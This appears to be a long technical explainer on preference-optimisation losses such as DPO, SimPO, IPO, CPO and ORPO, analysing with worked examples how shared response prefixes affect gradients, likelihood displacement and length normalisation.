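*A Common Pitfall* considers chosen and rejected responses that differ only in their last token. It keeps the internal vectors fixed, trains only the last layer, and assumes the model's prediction at the last position is spread evenly over $M$ tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. The two last-token gradients then have squared length $\frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2$ and dot product $-\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2$, where $h$ is the internal vector at that position. These values give $S^w \cdot D = \|h\|^2$ and $S^l \cdot D = -\|h\|^2$.

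The chosen last token therefore becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. But the full responses can both become more likely, which happens if $P \cdot D$ is greater than $\|h\|^2$, or both become less likely, which happens if it is less than $-\|h\|^2$.

Each additional shared token adds a term to $P \cdot D$, while $\|h\|^2$ stays the same. According to the paper's appendix, this is why a long prefix makes joint movement more likely. Suppose $\|h\|^2 = 1$ and each shared token contributes −0.02. With 20 shared tokens, the chosen response's log-probability changes by $+0.6C$ and the rejected one's by $-1.4C$. With 80 shared tokens, the changes are $-0.6C$ and $-2.6C$. The chosen response then becomes less likely even though its last token, the only one that differs from the rejected response, becomes more likely.

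The argument needs most of the terms to have the same sign, since terms of opposite sign offset each other. The last-layer formula above also gives a value near zero at any shared position where neither $c$ nor $r$ appears or was a plausible alternative. In this simplified model, the number of remaining shared positions therefore matters more than the length of the prefix.

### Repeated words after the divergence point

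Words that appear in both responses after the divergence point do not cancel, even if they are in the same order. The text before them differs, so the model assigns the two copies different probabilities, and their gradients differ too.

Suppose the rejected pencil solution has 79 where the chosen one has 69, and the remaining 19 tokens are the same in both. One of these tokens is "pencils", to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 after 69 and 0.8 after 79. The derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.1 in the chosen solution and 0.2 in the rejected one. The difference is −0.1, so if an adjustment to the logits carried over fully from one context to the other, training would lower the logit of "pencils" in both.

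*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to explain falling chosen likelihood, and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* restates the explanation token by token. The explanation covers pairs of responses that differ in a single token in the middle. Its main assumption is that the correct token makes the following text more predictable: at every later position, the token that actually appears is at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and every other token is at most as likely. Under this assumption, a DPO step raises the log-probability of the chosen token where the responses differ and lowers or leaves unchanged the log-probability of every later token in the chosen response.

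The sizes of these changes determine the outcome for the whole response. With the probabilities used earlier for 69 and 79 (0.6 and 0.3), the log-probability of 69 rises by 0.7 units. If all the remaining probability at the next position belongs to one alternative, the log-probability of "pencils" falls by 0.02 units. Nineteen such tokens would take back 0.38, and the chosen response would still become more likely. Beyond 35 tokens, the losses would outweigh the gain. *Smaug* therefore predicts the largest falls for pairs with an early difference and a long identical ending. (Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent this.)

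The prediction depends on how much an adjustment in one context carries over to the other. With no carry-over, the chosen copy of "pencils" would become more likely and the rejected copy less likely. The prediction would reverse if the repeated words were more predictable after the mistake than after the correct token.

*A Common Pitfall* tested the effect of an ending shared by both responses, using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to label the sentiment of short messages, and the rejected response always gave the wrong label. In one dataset, the responses were just "Positive" or "Negative". In others, the label was followed by "sentiment" or by "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen log-probability rose when the label stood alone but fell with either ending, and it fell more with the longer one. The gradients of the two labels pointed in partly opposite directions,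 while the gradients of some shared words were almost parallel across the two responses. Near-parallel gradients largely cancel when subtracted, so these results fit the idea that small remainders add up over a long ending.

The results fit the theory less well in another respect. In the datasets with an ending, the chosen log-probability fell even though the dot products never became large enough to violate the entanglement condition. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the first-order approximation is too loose. The comparison also varies only the text after the difference, so it does not test the claim about long prefixes.

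To show how much of a structured output is formatting, Fodeh and colleagues counted the tokens that determine whether a record is correct. These made up 20.0% of the tokens in the correct outputs of one dataset and 13.4% in another. They also describe "preferred-token erosion", in which the margin grows although a correct label becomes less likely. For example, a label's log-probability could fall by 0.5 while the other tokens in the chosen response gain 0.2 in total and the rejected response's log-probability falls by 1. The margin would then rise by 0.7.

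### Falling likelihood of the chosen response

DPO can make the chosen response less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on this effect, but researchers disagree about the cause. Several attribute it to pairs whose responses are too similar, though they measure similarity in different ways, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out.

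Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls during training but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than it started. They first looked for it in a setting with no shared response tokens and no repeated ending. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. They gave the model supervised training on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time.

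Displacement requires neither a shared prefix nor a repeated ending, since it also occurred with single-word responses. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

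The chosen token at the divergence point does become more likely when training adjusts the logits directly or adjusts only the last layer. In a full network, training also moves the internal vector $h$ towards the chosen token's row in the last-layer matrix and away from the rejected token's row. This raises the logit of every token whose row points in the direction of the difference between those two rows. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one row from the other can remove much of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes".

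For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^w$ be the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts the chosen tokens, and $H^l$ the corresponding sum for the rejected tokens. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H^w \cdot H^l - \|H^w\|^2 = H^w \cdot (H^l - H^w),$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. As with entanglement, the shared prefix cancels in the difference but remains in the other factor. If any two internal vectors had a dot product of 1, the pencil pair would score 100 × (120 − 100) = 2,000. The two suffixes alone would score 20 × (40 − 20) = 400. The formula thus implies that a long shared prefix makes displacement worse when the rejected response is the longer one. This may overstate the effect, because the score gives full weight to shared tokens that the model already predicts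 with near certainty.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the chosen log-probability fell. When they repeated the test with edit distance, the measure suggested in *Smaug*, they found no such pattern, and the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group. This is strong evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but weaker evidence about pairs that differ in a single token, because even the most similar pairs in a general dataset may differ in many places.

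Displacement can do practical harm. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the models had generated. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall.

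More recent experiments show that the pattern varies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both log-probabilities can fall when Pythia-410M, a small open model, trains on conversation data. *ACPO* (2026), which tested models that process images and text, found that the chosen response's reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to about −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, but Razin and colleagues' definition requires a fall below the starting level, not just below a peak. The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so at +2 the chosen response was still more likely than under the reference model.

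*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) gives a possible counterexample from translation. Its chosen responses are human corrections of machine translations, and its rejected responses are the uncorrected versions, so the two often share much of their wording. In English–German runs with two other preference losses, IPO and dCPO, the corrections stayed close to their original log-probability while the machine translations became less likely. Similar wording alone therefore does not guarantee that the chosen response's log-probability will fall, at least under those losses.

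### Correct tokens in the rejected suffix

The only mistake in the rejected pencil solution is the number 79. The division that follows is correct, but DPO applies the same coefficient to the wrong number and to the 39 tokens after it. Making "26" less likely after 79 would do little harm by itself, since a well-trained model should rarely write 79 there. But the update could also affect the weights the model uses for division elsewhere.

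*GAW-PO* gives an example in which nothing cancels. The task is to calculate the total travel time for flights of 8, 4 and 6 hours, with a 2-hour delay at each border, and return it as JSON. The chosen response has a single field containing the number 24. The rejected response wraps its JSON in code-block markers, gives the total as the text "18 hours", which leaves out the delays, and adds an unrequested field. Because the rejected response opens with a code-block marker, the two responses differ from the first token. DPO therefore penalises the correct braces and quotation marks as heavily as the wrong total.

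The method gives a rejected token a lower weight the more closely its gradient matches those of chosen responses. It computes the dot product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response, then with the average chosen gradient over the dataset, and keeps the larger value. It divides that value by the largest absolute value in the same rejected response, reverses the sign and applies the sigmoid function. In the travel example, the JSON structure gets low weights and the errors get higher ones.

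The scaled values lie between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The most heavily penalised token in a response therefore counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least penalised one. Since chosen tokens keep their full weight, the prefix coefficient of every shared token also lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. With $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's method averaged 41.99%, against 41.02% for DPO. The comparison is not entirely even, because the paper's method used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's.

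A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied $\beta$. The two methods performed similarly at the higher values. DPO performed best around $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. The gradient-based weights achieved their best average, 47.82%, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's best result at any $\beta$.

Two control runs at $\beta = 0.002$ help separate the possible causes. Giving every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, averaged 45.73%, and random weights averaged 44.46%. Most of the recovery from DPO's collapse therefore came from weakening the rejected side as a whole, which also gives shared tokens a positive coefficient. Choosing the weights by gradient added 2.09 percentage points over uniform weights. More than half of that gain came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where gradient-chosen weights scored 75.35% and uniform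 weights scored 62.40%. These results support distinguishing between rejected tokens, but they come from one model family and one dataset.

Credit assignment means working out which tokens made a response worse. Cancellation does part of this without any extra calculation, because it removes everything before the first difference. How much remains depends on the data. If the rejected response ended immediately after its mistake, DPO would penalise little else. *GAW-PO* describes an earlier method, Step-DPO, that comes closer to this case by pairing a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct steps, although someone or something must first locate the error. In the pencil pair, the responses already diverge at the error. Cancellation removes 80 of the rejected response's 120 tokens, but DPO still cannot distinguish the wrong number from the 39 tokens that follow it.

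## Length-normalised margins: SimPO, length-normalised DPO and averaged IPO

SimPO, length-normalised DPO and the averaged form of IPO all divide each response's score by the response's token count, so the shared prefix's gradient only partly cancels whenever the two responses differ in length.

### Why losses divide by length

A summed score depends on the number of tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both pencil solutions by 0.05. The chosen response's log-ratio is then 5, the rejected one's is 6, and the DPO margin is −1, even though every token gained equally. With averages, both scores would be 0.05 and the margin would be zero. In *Limite 1B*, a technical report on a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) say they average because, with sums, part of the gap between two responses reflects length rather than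 quality.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) encountered the same problem in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* when fitting a number for each prompt that controls how sharply the loss responds to the margin. Variation in response length alone can make these numbers differ between prompts. Averaging removes this effect in a simplified setting.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) makes a different argument. The average log-probability of a response is roughly what guides generation, whereas DPO trains the change in log-probability from a reference model. A pair can therefore have a large DPO margin while the rejected response has the higher average log-probability. In the paper's experiments, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs after DPO.

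Summing the per-token terms makes the margin independent of the shared tokens, while averaging them makes it independent of adding the same constant to every token's term. A loss that gives every token in a response the same weight can have both properties only if the responses are equally long. If each of the $m$ tokens in one response has weight $w$ and each of the $n$ tokens in the other has weight $v$, the shared tokens cancel when $w = v$, and the added constant cancels when $mw = nv$.

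### Deriving the prefix coefficient

The length-normalised margin is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} a_t^w - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t^l.$$

Every chosen token has weight $1/m$ and every rejected token has weight $1/n$, so the prefix coefficient is

$$\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{n - m}{mn}.$$

The coefficient is zero only if $m = n$. If the chosen response is shorter, the coefficient is positive and training raises the probability of the shared tokens; if it is longer, training lowers that probability. Neither the content of the shared tokens nor the quality of the responses affects the coefficient. As a fraction of the weight of a token in the shorter response, its size is one minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. This is 1/6 for the pencil pair, which matches the imbalance of 0.17 in the earlier numerical test, and it would be 1/2 if one response were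 twice as long as the other.

In the pencil example, each shared token has coefficient 1/100 − 1/120 = 1/600, so the 80 shared tokens total 0.133. The chosen suffix has 20 tokens of weight 1/100, totalling 0.2, and the rejected suffix has 40 tokens of weight 1/120, totalling 0.333. The prefix therefore accounts for 0.133 of a total absolute weight of 0.667, or 20%. The table compares this pair with three others that also share 80 tokens.

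| Chosen length | Rejected length | One shared token | Whole prefix | Chosen suffix | Rejected suffix | Prefix share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | +0.00167 | +0.133 | +0.200 | −0.333 | 20% |
| 120 | 100 | −0.00167 | −0.133 | +0.333 | −0.200 | 20% |
| 100 | 101 | +0.00010 | +0.008 | +0.200 | −0.208 | 2% |
| 85 | 300 | +0.00843 | +0.675 | +0.059 | −0.733 | 46% |

In each row, the weights of the prefix and the two suffixes add up to zero, apart from rounding. This holds for any pair, because dividing by length makes the weights within each response total exactly 1:

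$$\frac{k}{m} + \frac{m-k}{m} = 1 = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$k\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{n-k}{n} - \frac{m-k}{m}.$$

The total weight of the prefix (left side) equals the rejected suffix's weight minus the chosen suffix's weight (right side).

This identity also limits the prefix share. Write $A$ and $B$ for the absolute weights of the chosen and rejected suffixes. The prefix has absolute weight $|B - A|$, and $|B - A| + A + B$ is twice the larger of $A$ and $B$, so

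$$\text{prefix share} = \frac{|B - A|}{|B - A| + A + B} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\min(A, B)}{\max(A, B)}\right).$$

The share can't exceed one half, and it reaches that limit only when one suffix is empty. This requires one response to be a prefix of the other and to have no end marker. The last row of the table comes close because the chosen response ends only five tokens after the responses diverge.

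The shared prefix gets a large share of the weight when it takes up most of at least one response and the lengths also differ. A large difference in length isn't enough by itself. Two responses of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens have the same length ratio as the pencil solutions, but if they share only 80 tokens, the prefix gets 0.7% of the weight.

### From weights to gradients

The percentages above come only from token counts and do not measure gradient size. With a coefficient of 1/600, a shared token of probability 0.99 contributes about 0.000017 to the derivative with respect to its own logit. The number 69 in the chosen response, with probability 0.6 and weight 1/100, contributes 0.004, which is 240 times as much. A prefix with 20% of the weight could therefore supply far less than 20% of the gradient if its wording is routine, or more than 20% if it is full of surprising tokens.

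The sign of the coefficient matters as well as its size. An upward push on a shared token weakens as the token's probability approaches 1, because the derivative $1 - p$ shrinks. A downward push strengthens as the probability falls, and the derivative is 50 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Log-probabilities also cannot rise above zero, but they can fall without limit. Pairs in which the chosen response is longer are therefore riskier, since training on them lowers the probability of tokens that the chosen response needs. The push eases only as the pair's weight $\sigma(-\beta\bar\Delta)$ falls.

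Length normalisation adds a direct effect on the shared prefix to the indirect one that plain DPO already has. With $P$, $S^w$ and $S^l$ again standing for the summed token gradients of the prefix and the two suffixes, the prefix's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right)\|P\|^2 + P \cdot \left(\frac{S^w}{m} - \frac{S^l}{n}\right).$$

The first term always has the sign of $n - m$. It can counteract a fall in the prefix's likelihood when the chosen response is shorter, and it deepens such a fall when the chosen response is longer. The second term is the indirect effect, which can have either sign.

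At the divergence point, plain DPO directly changes only two logits, but unequal weights cause the other logits to change as well. In the pencil pair, with probabilities of 0.6 for 69 and 0.3 for 79, the derivative of the length-normalised margin is 0.0090 for the logit of 69, −0.0088 for that of 79, and −0.0002 for all other tokens combined. The last figure is small because the two responses have similar lengths.

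The pushes on a common opening such as "Here is" add up across a dataset. If chosen responses are longer about as often as they are shorter, the positive and negative coefficients largely offset one another. If judges tend to prefer longer answers, the opening gets a net downward push. Average lengths in real datasets fit both patterns. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained on a standard version of UltraFeedback, in which chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, and on a version with responses sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which the averages were 357 and 366. A pair with exactly the first two lengths would have a prefix coefficient of about −0.0005, and a pair with the second two would have about +0.00007. The net push on any particular opening depends on which pairs contain it, and short pairs count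 most because their coefficients are largest.

### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and the logistic loss and changes only the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\bar\Delta).$$

TRL's "sigmoid_norm" setting implements this formula. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of the papers behind TRL's settings, traces the normalisation to an ablation in *SimPO*. It adds that later training recipes, such as Tülu 3's, adopted it for DPO with a reference model.

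The shared prefix adds $\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{k} a_t$ to the margin. Before the first update the log-ratios are normally all zero, so this term is zero, but its gradient, $\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{k} g_t$, is generally not. Masking the prefix therefore changes the first update but not the first loss value, so testing for cancellation requires checking the gradient.

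Partway through training, when the log-ratios in the pencil example sum to 4, 3 and −5, the normalised margin is 0.078. The prefix accounts for 0.0067 of that, or about 9%.

Averaging also changes what $\beta$ means. At the start of training, summed DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives each suffix token a slope of 0.05. With averaged scores and the same $\beta$, a chosen token in the pencil pair has a slope of 0.0005. To restore roughly the original strength, $\beta$ must be multiplied by about the response length, which brings it to around 11 for this pair. This is why Khorasani and colleagues use separate symbols for the two constants, one for quantities measured per response and the other for quantities measured per token. Raising $\beta$ scales every token's weight by the same factor, so it strengthens the push on the shared prefix without changing the prefix's share of the total.

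Prignano and colleagues set $\beta = 5$ and trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Responses from two different models probably diverge within a few tokens, and such a short shared prefix hardly matters in long solutions. For example, five shared tokens in responses of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens account for about 0.025% of the weight. For data of this kind, the loss of cancellation is a poor reason to avoid length normalisation.

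Averaging the log-ratios removes one incentive connected with length, but the responses of the model Prignano and colleagues trained this way still grew. With room for about 127,000 response tokens, solutions became longer on all seven mathematics benchmarks after the DPO stage, and accuracy rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the mean length went from 27,725 to 35,506 tokens. When the researchers capped responses at about 61,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four, presumably because the cap cut off more of the longer solutions. They did not compare averaging with summed DPO, so it is unclear whether sums would have lengthened the solutions more.

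Khorasani and colleagues build another loss on the same normalised margin. They subtract a term that grows with the strength of the annotators' preference, then divide the result by the number fitted to the prompt, which always lies between 1/2 and 2. The subtraction affects only the pair's weight, and the division at most doubles or halves every token's coefficient. Both operations treat the two copies of a shared token alike, so neither restores the cancellation or changes the prefix share.

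### SimPO

SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability under the trained model. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{m}\log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n}\log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The positive constant $\gamma$ is a target for the scaled difference between the two averages. The pair keeps more than half of its maximum weight until the difference reaches $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues found that $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well in all their setups. Hugging Face suggests $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.375$ for reproducing the paper, which sets the target at a difference of 0.55 in average log-probability per token.

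The reference model is frozen, so dropping it leaves the prefix coefficient at $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$, before scaling by $\beta$. For a given pair and model, SimPO and length-normalised DPO with the same $\beta$ produce gradients in the same direction that differ only through the pair's weight.

In SimPO, the shared prefix shifts the margin even before training, whereas in length-normalised DPO it does not. Suppose the untrained model gives the 80 shared tokens of the pencil pair an average log-probability of −0.2, the chosen suffix −0.5 and the rejected suffix −0.6. The totals are −16, −10 and −24, so the responses average −0.26 and −0.333, a difference of 0.073. Without the prefix terms, the difference would be 0.1, so the prefix shifts the margin by −16/600 = −0.027. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.375$, this raises the pair's starting weight from 0.75 to 0.77. The change is small,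 but it applies to every token in the pair, including those after the divergence point.

The raw log-probability of a prefix is never positive, so the shift has the opposite sign to the prefix coefficient. Compared with the margin the suffixes alone would give, the prefix lowers the margin when the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one and raises it when the chosen response is longer.

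Log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, which limits how much the shared tokens can contribute later in training. In this example, raising all 80 of them to probability 1 would add 0.027 to the difference between the averages, about 5% of the 0.55 target. If the labels were swapped, so that the chosen response was the longer one, lowering the shared tokens' log-probabilities would increase the SimPO margin instead. Lowering each by 1, which reduces the token's probability to 37% of its original value in both responses, would add 0.133, nearly a quarter of the target, and further reductions would add more. Other terms in the gradient may well counteract this change.

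### Summed and averaged IPO

IPO replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared distance from a target. Azar and colleagues introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. In Hugging Face's summary of their argument, DPO's transformation of the preference probabilities exaggerates preferences that are close to certain, which weakens the pull towards the reference model and leads to overfitting. Meng and colleagues, who used IPO as a baseline, give its loss for one pair as

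$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the summed DPO margin and $\tau$ is a positive constant. Both copies of a shared token have weight 1, so the shared prefix cancels exactly, as it does in DPO. Averaged IPO puts $\bar\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$, and the prefix coefficient is then $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$.

A training library's "IPO" loss may use either summed or averaged log-ratios. For TRL's "ipo" setting, Hugging Face's table of losses gives no formula and doesn't mention averages, and the entry in the *Paper Index* doesn't specify the form either. Anyone who relies on the cancellation needs to check the code of the installed version. Passing fixed log-probabilities to the loss function also distinguishes the two forms. With the log-ratios of 7 and −1 from the pencil example and a target of 5, the summed loss is $(8 - 5)^2 = 9$,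 while the averaged loss is $(0.078 - 5)^2$, or about 24.2. The first loss value in a training run is $1/(4\tau^2)$ for both forms, because both margins start at zero.

Averaging changes the unit of IPO's target from nats to nats per token. A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is for the chosen response's log-ratio to exceed the rejected one's by 5 nats in total under summed IPO, but by 5 nats per token under averaged IPO. If the shared tokens of the pencil pair keep their probabilities and the chosen suffix starts with a total log-probability of −10, the chosen side can contribute at most 10/100 = 0.1 nats per token. To make up the other 4.9, the rejected suffix's log-probability would have to fall by at least 588 nats, or almost 15 for each of its 40 tokens. A value of $\tau$ tuned for sums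 is therefore unusable for averages. For this pair, $\tau = 11$ would give a comparable target of about 0.045 nats per token, which is 5 nats spread over 110 tokens.

Changing the probabilities of the shared tokens can move an averaged margin closer to its target, but not a summed one. Suppose the target is 0.1 nats per token and the pencil pair's margin is 0.078, as it was partway through training. The gap would close if the chosen suffix gained 2.2 nats or the rejected suffix lost 2.6. It would also close if the shared prefix gained 13 nats, or 0.16 per shared token. That gain would bring the loss to zero, but it would multiply the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, so the model would be no better at telling the correct subtraction from the wrong one.

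The squared loss also penalises margins above the target, so the gradient on the shared tokens reverses once the averaged margin passes the target. If the chosen response is shorter, training then lowers the probability of the shared tokens instead of raising it. The gradient doesn't reverse in length-normalised DPO or SimPO, because their losses keep falling as the margin grows.

### Ablations that switch normalisation on or off

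Meng and colleagues consider length normalisation crucial to SimPO and report that removing it tends to produce longer but lower-quality responses. Removing it also restores the cancellation of the shared prefix, so in principle the ablation includes the effect of the prefix coefficient. But it also changes the balance between the two suffixes and the scale of the margin relative to $\gamma$. A longer response has more total weight than a shorter one under sums but the same total weight under averages, and this difference alone could explain a shift towards longer outputs.

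On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% after SimPO and 40.3% after DPO, and a Mistral 7B base model reached 21.5% after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO. These gains can't be attributed to averaging alone, because SimPO also removes the reference model and adds a target $\gamma$. For the instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Separately sampled chat responses often diverge early, so most shared prefixes were probably short compared with the responses and had little effect on the results.

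Huang and colleagues ran an ablation in the other direction, adding normalisation to a loss that keeps the reference model. Their method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to choose the better of the two responses and records how much attention each response token receives in that choice. It scales these values to total 1 within each response and uses them as token weights. The main version multiplies the weights by the response's length, so that they total $m$ and $n$ as in DPO. The length-normalised version omits this multiplication. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

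| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights total the response length | 60.77% | 58.29% | 7.19 | 52.06% |
| Weights total 1 (length-normalised) | 62.00% | 55.69% | 6.79 | 44.59% |

Normalisation slightly improved the measure that corrects for length but worsened the other three. The largest decline was in the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the normalised loss optimises the average reward per token, although the underlying goal is the total reward of a response.

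They also raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 for the normalised version. At the dataset's average response length of about 360 tokens, the old setting gave a combined strength of about 1.8, so the two versions differ less than their raw values of $\beta$. The difference can still be large for individual pairs. The combined strength for a 100-token response rose from 0.5 to 2.0, which shifts influence towards short responses.

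The attention weights make the ablation even less informative about the shared prefix. The two copies of a shared token appear at different places in the judging prompt, with different text before them, so they generally get different amounts of attention. Most shared tokens therefore fail to cancel in either version. The first token is an exception. It tends to get a lot of attention whatever it is, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to one over the response's length in any response of at least five tokens. Multiplying by the length makes this weight 1 in both responses, so a shared first token cancels. In the length-normalised version, its coefficient is $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$, so it no longer cancels, but a benchmark score can't separate the effect of this change from everything else that changed.

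The results of Khorasani and colleagues have a similar limitation: their full method combines length normalisation with preference-strength margins and the fitted prompt scale, so the results reflect the combined effect of all three. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method won 68.0% of comparisons against DPO on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800, counting ties as partial wins. Its responses were also shorter on average.

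None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prefix. An experiment could do so by training two models on the same pairs, with the same $\beta$ and the same suffix weights of $1/m$ and $1/n$, and masking the shared tokens in the loss for only one of them. The responses in each pair would need a long shared prefix and clearly different lengths, such as near-identical JSON records with an entry added or deleted. According to the derivation, the shared tokens should become more likely relative to the masked run on pairs with a shorter chosen response, and less likely on pairs with a longer one. Training separately on each kind of pair would keep the two effects from offsetting each other.

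## Reference-free losses and losses that weight each response separately

SimPO drops DPO's reference model, divides each score by the response's length, and adds the target $\gamma$. Of these three changes, only the division stops the shared tokens from cancelling. Shared tokens still cancel exactly in a reference-free loss that sums log-probabilities, but not in several losses that keep the reference model, even when the responses are equally long.

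### Summed scores without a reference model

DPO has to store and run two models. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid this cost when training translation models. The preference term of their method, CPO, is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta M), \qquad M = \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x).$$

Each shared token has weight 1 in both totals, so its two terms cancel in $M$ and in the gradient. In the pencil example, the untrained model gave the shared prefix a total log-probability of −16, the chosen suffix −10 and the rejected suffix −24. $M$ is therefore 14 with or without the prefix.

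The DPO margin is $M$ minus $M_{\text{ref}}$, the same difference under the reference model. The shared tokens cancel in $M_{\text{ref}}$ too, so it depends only on the suffixes, and it stays constant throughout training. DPO and its summed reference-free relatives therefore share one form,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(M - c)\big),$$

where $c$ is $M_{\text{ref}}$ in DPO, zero in CPO's preference term, and $\gamma/\beta$ in SimPO without length normalisation. The constant affects the pair's weight but not the direction of its gradient.

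With $\beta = 0.1$, the pencil pair starts with a weight of 0.50 in DPO and 0.20 in CPO. With the labels swapped, it would still start at 0.50 in DPO but at 0.80 in CPO. Without a reference model, training initially gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. Since longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, the chosen response will be the longer one in many of these pairs.

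Xu and colleagues derive their loss by replacing DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution, which makes the reference terms cancel. The terms cancel only if the distribution gives every complete response the same probability. A model that picked each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give shorter responses higher probability, making $M_{\text{ref}}$ about 230 for the pencil pair. They also prove that, up to a constant, the reference-free loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss when the reference model is an ideal model of the chosen responses. Ordinary DPO uses the starting model as its reference, so the theorem does not cover it.

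Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately from training, which weakens the case for dropping that model to save memory. Hugging Face documents a TRL option that does this by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) suggests that SimPO's target $\gamma$ itself acts as a reference model, representing a hypothetical good model that prefers the chosen response by the same amount, per token, in every pair. As evidence, the paper reports that adding such a target to DPO, which already has a reference model, steadily reduced performance. Whichever interpretation is right, $\gamma$ is a constant and leaves the prefix coefficient unchanged.

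### ORPO's odds ratio

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also has no reference model, but its score is not a sum over tokens. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, define

$$\log P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1 - P},$$

and use the preference term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_w}{\text{odds}_l}\right).$$

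The full loss multiplies this term by a constant $\lambda$ and adds a supervised loss on the chosen response.

$P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole response, as the $N$-th root in the paper's appendix shows. The paper is therefore misleading when it interprets odds of $k$ as the model being $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not. A 100-token response with $P = 0.6$ has odds of 1.5, but the model would generate that exact response with a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$.

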